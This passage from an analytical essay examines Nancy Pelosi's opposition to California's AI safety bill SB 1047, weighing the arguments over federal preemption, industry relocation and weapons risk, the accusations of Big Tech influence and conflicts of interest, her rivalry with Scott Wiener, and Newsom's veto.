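Pelosi had already taken the opposite side from Kwon on internet regulation. In September 2018, after the Trump administration had reversed the federal net neutrality rules, she appeared with Wiener to support his California net neutrality bill. She said it would restore those protections, improve on them and "lead the way in the rest of the country".

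She went further in 2022, when as Speaker she had power over a federal bill. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which a House committee had approved, would have overridden much of California's privacy law. Pelosi praised the committee for winning consumers a right to sue, but said state leaders had told her that the bill did not guarantee the same essential protections as California's law (ACA International, 2022).

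Axios' *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill* (2022) quotes Pelosi as saying "states must be allowed to address rapid changes in technology". The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022) said her position could kill the bill, which never reached a full House vote. In an article about that dispute, Brookings complained that California's pride in its own law now stood in the way of a national one.

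Pelosi could oppose one state bill without contradicting this record. But Lofgren and Eshoo, who had also defended California's privacy laws, explained why they thought AI was different, and Pelosi never argued that it was.

She returned to the subject on 26 November 2025, when she signed a letter to the leaders of both houses of Congress, published by Doris Matsui's office (2025). The letter opposed a federal ban on state AI laws and an executive order that President Trump was preparing. It also praised Wiener's successor to SB 1047, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom had signed that September. The signers called SB 53 a "common-sense framework" that helped protect the public without slowing innovation or overburdening smaller developers. Khanna and Bera, who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, also signed. Lofgren's name is not on the letter, but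 that does not necessarily mean she disagreed.

The joint letter Pelosi signed is strongly worded, though it is weaker evidence of her views than a statement of her own. The signers wrote that supporters of a ban on state laws had the relationship between safety rules and innovation "exactly backwards". They also wrote that the federal government had yet to enact, "or even seriously discuss", a comprehensive AI safety or accountability law.

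Pelosi could prefer SB 53 to SB 1047 without contradicting herself, because SB 53 was a much lighter law. Her later complaint about Congress is harder to reconcile with her 2024 statement, which began by describing how much work Congress was doing on AI. Republicans had since won the Senate and the White House, so she had less reason for optimism, but Congress had not passed such a law under President Biden either.

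### Whether Congress would act

Wiener answered Lofgren on 11 August 2024, before Pelosi spoke. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he wrote that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law since computers used floppy disks, and that it had failed to act on data privacy, social media and net neutrality.

Sunny Gandhi, Encode Justice's vice president for political affairs, later made the same case to Pelosi and the eight members. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi pointed out that federal preemption exists for exactly this situation, and that Congress could pass its own law on the same risks and override California's. SB 1047 would not have taken power away from Congress, although companies would have had to comply with it until Congress overrode it.

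On the day of the veto, House Science Committee Democrats quoted Lofgren as saying that Congress and the administration were both "moving on AI governance". Events since then have favored Wiener. The House task force that Pelosi had praised did not endorse a ban on state AI laws. It recommended studying existing federal and state rules, according to *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (2025), from Doris Matsui's office.

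In March 2025, OpenAI went beyond Kwon's letter and used its proposals for the AI Action Plan to ask the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws. House Republicans then passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. By November, Republican leaders were considering another attempt through the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress (2025).

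Trump's December executive order sought a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 conflicting state ones, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration had to rely on other pressure, such as threatening to withhold broadband money. Wiener called such efforts "shameful" in a February 2026 speech, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026).

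In June 2026, Obernolte, one of the two task force leaders Pelosi had named, and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act that would create a national framework and preempt state laws. Trahan had signed the November letter with Pelosi, so at least some opponents of a bare moratorium were willing to negotiate over preemption if it came with federal rules.

But Congress had not filled the gap by December 2026. A month earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still proposing legislation to require risk assessments and outside testing at frontier labs. States had moved faster. According to Capitol Releases, New York built on SB 53 with its RAISE Act, and in 2026 Illinois passed the first law requiring third-party safety audits.

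Scott Wiener also wants a federal AI law. His campaign for Congress proposed a federal AI safety regulator and national disclosure rules that build on SB 53. He and OpenAI disagreed mainly about what states should do until such a law exists.

### Whether companies would leave

Lofgren had warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California. Wiener replied that businesses had made similar predictions about the state's privacy law and had been wrong. Fortune (2024) reported that he called the warning a "tired argument" when OpenAI repeated it. A company could avoid the bill only by giving up its business in California, as he had told the founders in July.

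Gandhi added that leaving such a large market to avoid fairly small compliance costs would make little business sense. He cited AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of regional economies, who thought Silicon Valley could easily handle light regulation.

These replies answer the threat to move headquarters well. They are weaker against the threat to withhold models, because a law that applies to products offered in California, wherever the company is based, gives a company a reason to keep its products out of the state. Lofgren's example of Meta in Europe concerned withholding models. California's market makes withholding expensive for a company that sells access to its models, but Meta was giving its Llama models away and had less revenue to lose.

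SB 53 was a partial test of these arguments. Before Newsom signed it, OpenAI again told him that labs should have to meet only federal standards, and Andreessen Horowitz again raised the dormant Commerce Clause, according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, a TechCrunch interview. Once it was law, however, OpenAI said it was "pleased" that California had created a path toward harmonization with the federal government, and Meta called the law "a positive step", both quoted in the letter Pelosi signed. Anthropic had endorsed it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released new frontier models since the law took effect in January 2026.

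But SB 53 is a weaker law than the one Lofgren was worried about. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB 1047's cap for a first violation would have been about $10 million even for a model just over the cost threshold. SB 53 has no rule against releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also omits SB 1047's outside audits, which Wiener has predicted could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. The aftermath of SB 53 suggests that California can regulate frontier AI without driving the industry away, but we can't infer from it how Meta would have responded to liability for altered copies of its models.

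### Whether developers could meet the tests

In a statement quoted by The Voice of San Francisco, Wiener replied to Pelosi that all the large AI labs had already promised to perform the tests SB 1047 required, and that some people were now claiming the same tests would harm innovation. He had told Lofgren about the commitments companies had made to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul, and had argued that waiting for perfectly clear standards would mean never legislating.

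This is a good answer to anyone who says that testing is impossible, but a weaker one to a company worried about liability. A lab that makes a voluntary promise can largely decide what counts as adequate testing, while SB 1047 would have let a court decide after something had gone wrong.

The two sides also disagreed over whether federal guidance existed. Lofgren said it did not, while Gandhi said NIST had released it in July 2024. Wiener more accurately called it a detailed draft that was not yet final.

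On open-weight models, Gandhi pointed out that responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model. That protected the original developer from responsibility for a well-funded company's changes but not for cheap ones, and people could strip a model's safeguards for a few dollars. When Wiener repeated his claim about the shutdown requirement to Lofgren, the August amendments had not yet made it accurate.

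### Whether the weapons risks were hypothetical

Wiener answered Lofgren's complaint about neglected present-day harms by listing nine other bills on them, and said about 30 AI bills were still moving through the legislature. He added that several companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those bills. He didn't name the companies, but his remark weakens the industry's claim that it only wanted lawmakers to target misuse instead.

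He also rejected the word "hypothetical". OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified chemical and biological weapons as a potential threat from their models, and he quoted Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected advanced models to soon be able to create novel pathogens. Gandhi made the stronger claim that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance" with acquiring biological weapons.

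The best later experiment gives Lofgren some support on the models of that period. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks, even though the models were about a year newer than those available when Lofgren and Gandhi were writing. The trial did not test what a trained biologist could do with the same help, a danger that SB 1047 was also meant to cover.

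Models had improved by the time the trial came out, and they kept improving. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of the company's risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold concerns existing weapons, while a higher one covers novel weapons, the kind Esvelt had predicted. This was a judgment about risk and doesn't show that anyone has built a weapon with the model's help. But SB 1047 was written mostly for models that did not yet exist in 2024, and two years later a leading developer considered the danger real enough to prepare for.

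## The charge that Pelosi sided with Big Tech

The week after Pelosi's statement, supporters of SB 1047 began offering an explanation for why she and her colleagues sounded so much like the industry. The mildest version came from Encode Justice, in Gandhi's open letter to Pelosi and the eight House members. He wrote that their arguments "clearly echo" the talking points of companies that resist regulation, but he allowed that this might be "unintentional" and didn't mention money.

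Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who was writing a book on the economics of AI, went much further. On the day of the Assembly vote, he described the Pelosi household's technology shares and the industry's donations to her colleagues in The American Prospect. In *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin after the veto, he called national Democrats the industry's "most powerful allies". He wrote in The Guardian that the bill's "death knell" probably came from Pelosi.

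Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* called the motives of the Democrats who opposed the bill "transparent" and pointed to Ron Conway, an investor and major donor close to both Pelosi and Newsom. Scott Alexander's account on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, was more tentative and relied mostly on anonymous supporters of the bill. Pelosi's involvement surprised him most. His "boring explanation" was that she represents San Francisco and has many friends and donors who invest in technology. His "more conspiratorial" explanations were her family's AI shares and a wish to deny Wiener a victory.

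Some news reports took the industry's role for granted. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* said that proponents of AI had "rallied" Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi to help kill the bill, but did not say who had approached them or how.

The accusations combine three claims: that Pelosi repeated the industry's arguments, that she had an interest in the outcome, and that the industry caused her to oppose the bill. Her critics often treat evidence for one as proof of the others.

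### Repeating the industry's arguments

The claim that lawmakers repeated the industry's arguments fits the House letters better than it fits Pelosi, whose statement contained few of those arguments. Gandhi treated her statement as if it restated the delegation letter, and rebutted points about testing, open source and departing companies that she had not made. Transformer wrote that "these lawmakers" insisted on federal regulation, which she had not done either. Still, she chose to refer readers to Lofgren, Li and the others, so she bears some responsibility for what readers found there.

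People with no stake in Google or Meta also made these arguments. On 8 August 2024 Mozilla (2024), which develops the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They said nobody expects the developer of a word processor to guarantee that no one will write a ransom note with it, and that general-purpose AI models deserve similar treatment. They praised CalCompute but thought "reasonable assurance" was too vague and the proposed Frontier Model Division would have too much freedom to decide which models the law covered.

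The August amendments replaced that legal standard and removed the division, but Mozilla still objected after the legislature passed the bill. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that a developer could test a model properly and still be liable if someone else modified it and caused harm. He also said that Mozilla wanted AI regulation and that California could lead on it, which is close to what Pelosi said she wanted.

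Academics also objected to the bill. According to CalChamber, researchers from seven University of California campuses, along with graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from Stanford and the University of Southern California, signed a statement against it. They feared that companies would release fewer open models for them to study, and they called the forecasting of AI risks unscientific. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor, made similar arguments, though he is less independent because he also runs an AI investment fund.

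Other researchers supported the bill, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited in the field. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) concluded that both sides generally wanted innovation and safety but disagreed about how likely and how imminent the harms were. A politician could have taken either side without being influenced by lobbyists. But Transformer fairly complained that Pelosi called the bill "ill informed" without acknowledging that some of the best-informed people in the field had endorsed it.

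Both sides also said they were resisting Big Tech. Pelosi wanted small entrepreneurs and academics to dominate AI, while Wiener described the veto as a setback for anyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations". Some opponents had called the bill a plot by the largest AI companies to burden their smaller rivals, but Alexander pointed out that Google, Meta and OpenAI then came out against it. Their opposition is good evidence that they didn't expect to profit from the bill, though it could still have harmed small firms, since some of them relied on Meta's open models.

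Pelosi did side with Big Tech in the sense that she opposed SB 1047, as Google and Meta did. Mozilla opposed it too, so the accusation has to depend on why she opposed it.

### Her husband's shares

Pelosi's financial disclosure for 2023 showed that her household held between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Lovely asked whether this was a conflict of interest. Her spokesperson said that Pelosi "does not own any stocks" and that she doesn't know of transactions beforehand or take part in them afterwards.

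This addresses a suspicion about trading, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Her household was richer when these four companies did well, no matter who owned the shares or decided when to sell them. That gave her a financial reason to care about the AI industry, and she did not mention it when she opposed the bill.

The shares are harder to connect to SB 1047 in particular. Google wrote letters against the bill, but Microsoft took no position. Amazon belonged to Chamber of Progress, which fought the bill, but had also invested in Anthropic, which came close to endorsing it. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so it would have suffered if the law had slowed the training of large models.

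Investors do not seem to have expected that. Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill who writes the blog thezvi, checked how share prices responded when the bill's prospects changed. On 17 September, after Newsom publicly worried about the bill's "chilling effect", bettors on the prediction market Polymarket cut its chances from 46 to 20 percent. Technology shares barely reacted, and did not move much on the Monday after the veto.

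Mowshowitz concluded that the bill had posed little threat to the industry. If he is right, the Pelosis also had little to gain from its defeat. The test is rough, because many investors may have already expected a veto, and because a threat to the supply of quartz for chipmaking complicated trading that Monday. Pelosi may also have expected a larger effect from the bill than investors did, since she warned that it would harm innovation.

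Lovely also reported that Pelosi's husband, Paul, bought 20,000 Nvidia shares in June and July 2024 for an estimated $2.4 million, and sold 5,000 Microsoft shares in July for about $2.1 million. The bill had been public since February, and buying shares in one AI company while selling shares in another is not an obvious bet on the bill's failure, even if the dates look suspicious next to Pelosi's mid-August statement. The trades show that the family was actively investing in the sector, which the annual disclosure had already made clear.

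### Donations to her colleagues, and Li's company

The best-known figure in Lovely's reporting, $4.2 million in donations, covers Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, not Pelosi. Among the top 20 contributors over their careers, leading AI companies and investors gave about $2.7 million, and software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill gave another $1.5 million. Google accounted for nearly $1 million. Together, the AI and software donors supplied almost half of what the three had received from their top contributors.

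The totals cover whole careers, mostly long before SB 1047, and include donations from companies' employees. All three members represented parts of Silicon Valley, where many constituents work for such companies. A better test would compare them with members who had similar districts and donors but stayed out of the fight. The donations do show that the colleagues Pelosi cited as authorities had long-standing ties to the companies the bill would have regulated.

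Pelosi had reason to know about one of those ties. Lofgren's daughter is a lawyer at Google. After reporters discovered this in 2021, a watchdog group asked Pelosi, then Speaker, to negotiate Lofgren's recusal from her antitrust oversight roles, but Lofgren kept them. Several of Lofgren's objections to SB 1047 were good, and the tie doesn't make any of them wrong, but Pelosi presented her to the public simply as a knowledgeable colleague.

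Pelosi did much the same with Li, whom she described as "one of the top AI thinkers globally". Li had founded World Labs, a billion-dollar startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Lovely pointed out that neither Li's Fortune article nor Pelosi's statement mentioned this. The omission was serious because Pelosi was recommending Li as an independent academic guide while Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's fiercest opponents, had invested in her company.

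Lovely's stronger accusation, that Li "parroted" the firm's talking points, does not follow from the investment. Li ran an institute at Stanford and had her own reasons to worry about researchers' access to open models. There is also no evidence that Pelosi knew who had funded World Labs, though her staff could have found out fairly easily.

### Whether the industry caused her opposition

Conway is the most direct link anyone has proposed between the industry and Pelosi. According to Transformer, he owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French AI company Mistral, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill, and seemingly threatened to ruin Wiener's career over it. Alexander also thought Conway had lobbied, but said he didn't fully understand why. Conway had no more money in AI than many other investors, and he may have believed that the bill was bad for innovation. Anthropic, one of the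 companies he had invested in, had ended up favorable to the bill.

Conway's friendship with Pelosi gave him the opportunity to persuade her, but neither account describes a conversation between them about SB 1047, so it is unclear whether he tried.

The evidence of contact between the industry and the other House members is somewhat better. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz was the first to publish the delegation letter, according to The Guardian, so someone with a copy had given it to the firm or to a person close to it. Transformer wrote that the firm "appears to have the ear of Lofgren". But sharing a finished letter with an ally is normal in politics and doesn't show who wrote it. Pelosi also hadn't signed the letter.

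Deference to Lofgren explains the content of Pelosi's statement at least as well as siding with Big Tech does. Lofgren's committee and its staff handled AI policy. She organized the delegation letter and personally lobbied lawmakers, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Pelosi spoke out a day after that letter and left the detail to her colleagues.

Deference doesn't explain why Pelosi spoke up. Lovely found that she had apparently never before opposed a fellow Democrat's state bill in her decades in Congress. Lofgren may have asked her to oppose this one, although no one has reported that she did.

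Concern for San Francisco's economy is another plausible reason for Pelosi's opposition. The city's mayor, London Breed, also opposed the bill, and KQED reported that she warned of "unnecessary bureaucracy" and damage to the local economy. Breed was a longtime ally of Wiener's, so she probably didn't oppose the bill out of hostility toward him. Pelosi, who represented the same city, could easily have shared her worry.

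Voters seem to have felt differently. In September the AI Policy Institute wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, to answer complaints that its earlier questions were biased. It found that 62 percent of Californians supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, with support at 68 percent among Democrats. Most people had probably thought little about the bill, and the poll covered the whole state rather than just her district, but it gives no sign that Pelosi was following public opinion. If she was speaking for constituents, they were the city's employers and investors, which her defenders could call representing San Francisco and her critics would call siding with the industry.

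### The rivalry with Wiener

Wiener's interest in Pelosi's seat was public well before he wrote SB 1047. Symon (2023) reported in *State Senator Scott Wiener Explores Possible 2024 House Run in Pelosi's District* that he had set up an exploratory committee in March 2023. By the summer of 2024, observers expected him to run when she retired, possibly against her daughter Christine. Pelosi denied that this influenced her position on the bill, and critics have produced no evidence that it did. She had also praised Wiener generously over net neutrality in 2018, but he was not yet an obvious successor.

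The relationship did get worse. Axios' *Scott Wiener launches bid for Pelosi's seat* (2025) reported that Wiener entered the race on 22 October 2025, although he had earlier indicated he would wait for her to retire. Pelosi announced her retirement the next month. Christine Pelosi did not run for the seat, and KQED reported that she was considering running for the state Senate in 2028.

On 18 May 2026, about two weeks before the primary, Pelosi endorsed Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Miller (2026) called this a "public rebuke" of Wiener, who had once described Pelosi as his hero. Pelosi praised Chan's leadership as a supervisor and chair of the board's budget committee, and her experience as an immigrant and a mother. She did not mention AI in the reported remarks.

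Mission Local (2026) traced Pelosi's coolness toward Wiener to his early campaign announcement, which had displeased her camp. He made that announcement more than a year after her statement on SB 1047, so it cannot explain the statement. Her endorsement of Chan may also have had as much to do with another candidate, Saikat Chakrabarti, a former aide to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez who had clashed with Pelosi. Chan was competing with him for second place, and only two candidates could advance to the November election.

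Wiener won anyway, leading Connie Chan 55.5 percent to 44.5 percent when she conceded on 4 November (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*).

The succession theory looks weaker than it did in 2024, because the daughter whose path Pelosi was supposedly clearing never entered the race and the best-documented quarrel with Wiener came later. But the theory was about what Pelosi wanted in August 2024, and her plans may have changed since then. The endorsement shows that she preferred someone else in 2026, but it is poor evidence of her motives two years earlier.

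### Her effect on the veto

Lovely's "death knell" is a claim about Pelosi's power, and it would matter even if her motives were innocent. Her statement did not stop the legislature from passing the bill within two weeks, and it doesn't seem to have convinced bettors that the bill would fail. A month after she spoke, bettors on Polymarket still put its chances at 46 percent, and the odds dropped sharply only when Newsom himself commented. Still, her opposition could already have lowered the 46 percent figure, and Newsom may have found it easier to veto a Democratic bill after the former Speaker had criticized it.

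Newsom's explanation differed from Pelosi's. In his veto message, which thezvi reprints in full, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's "most basic functions", regardless of whether the system was used in high-risk settings. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

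Pelosi then thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academia. Mowshowitz pointed out that this made little sense as a response to his veto message, because Newsom had criticized the bill for not covering smaller models. Either Pelosi had not read his reasons closely or she did not think they were the real ones.

Many supporters of the bill didn't believe them either. They doubted that Newsom would have signed a broader version, particularly since he had recently worried about the chilling effect of this one. Mowshowitz thought the real causes were a mixture of concern for innovation, industry lobbying and presidential ambition. Teri Olle, whose group Economic Security California Action co-sponsored the bill, blamed the "enduring power and influence" of the technology industry. Alexander thought Newsom owed favors to Conway, who had given $200,000 to help him survive a recall election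 in 2021, and also named the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. He didn't mention Pelosi in that part of his account.

Newsom didn't identify the caller in his remark about the last person on the call. KQED reported that industry insiders on both sides, local members of Congress and people from Hollywood lobbied his office heavily in September. No public account places Pelosi on one of those calls.

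Newsom may not have needed much persuading. The Los Angeles Times reported that he had been friends with technology executives since his years as mayor of San Francisco, and that his dislike of regulation began when the city made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. His aides rejected the idea that he was slow to regulate, and that year he had signed a law on addictive social media feeds that Chamber of Progress opposed.

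Pelosi had recommended Li as a guide to a better approach, and on the day of the veto Newsom named Li as one of three experts who would help California develop guardrails for AI. He could easily have thought of Li without Pelosi's advice, since Li was one of the best-known AI researchers in the state and had publicly opposed the bill.
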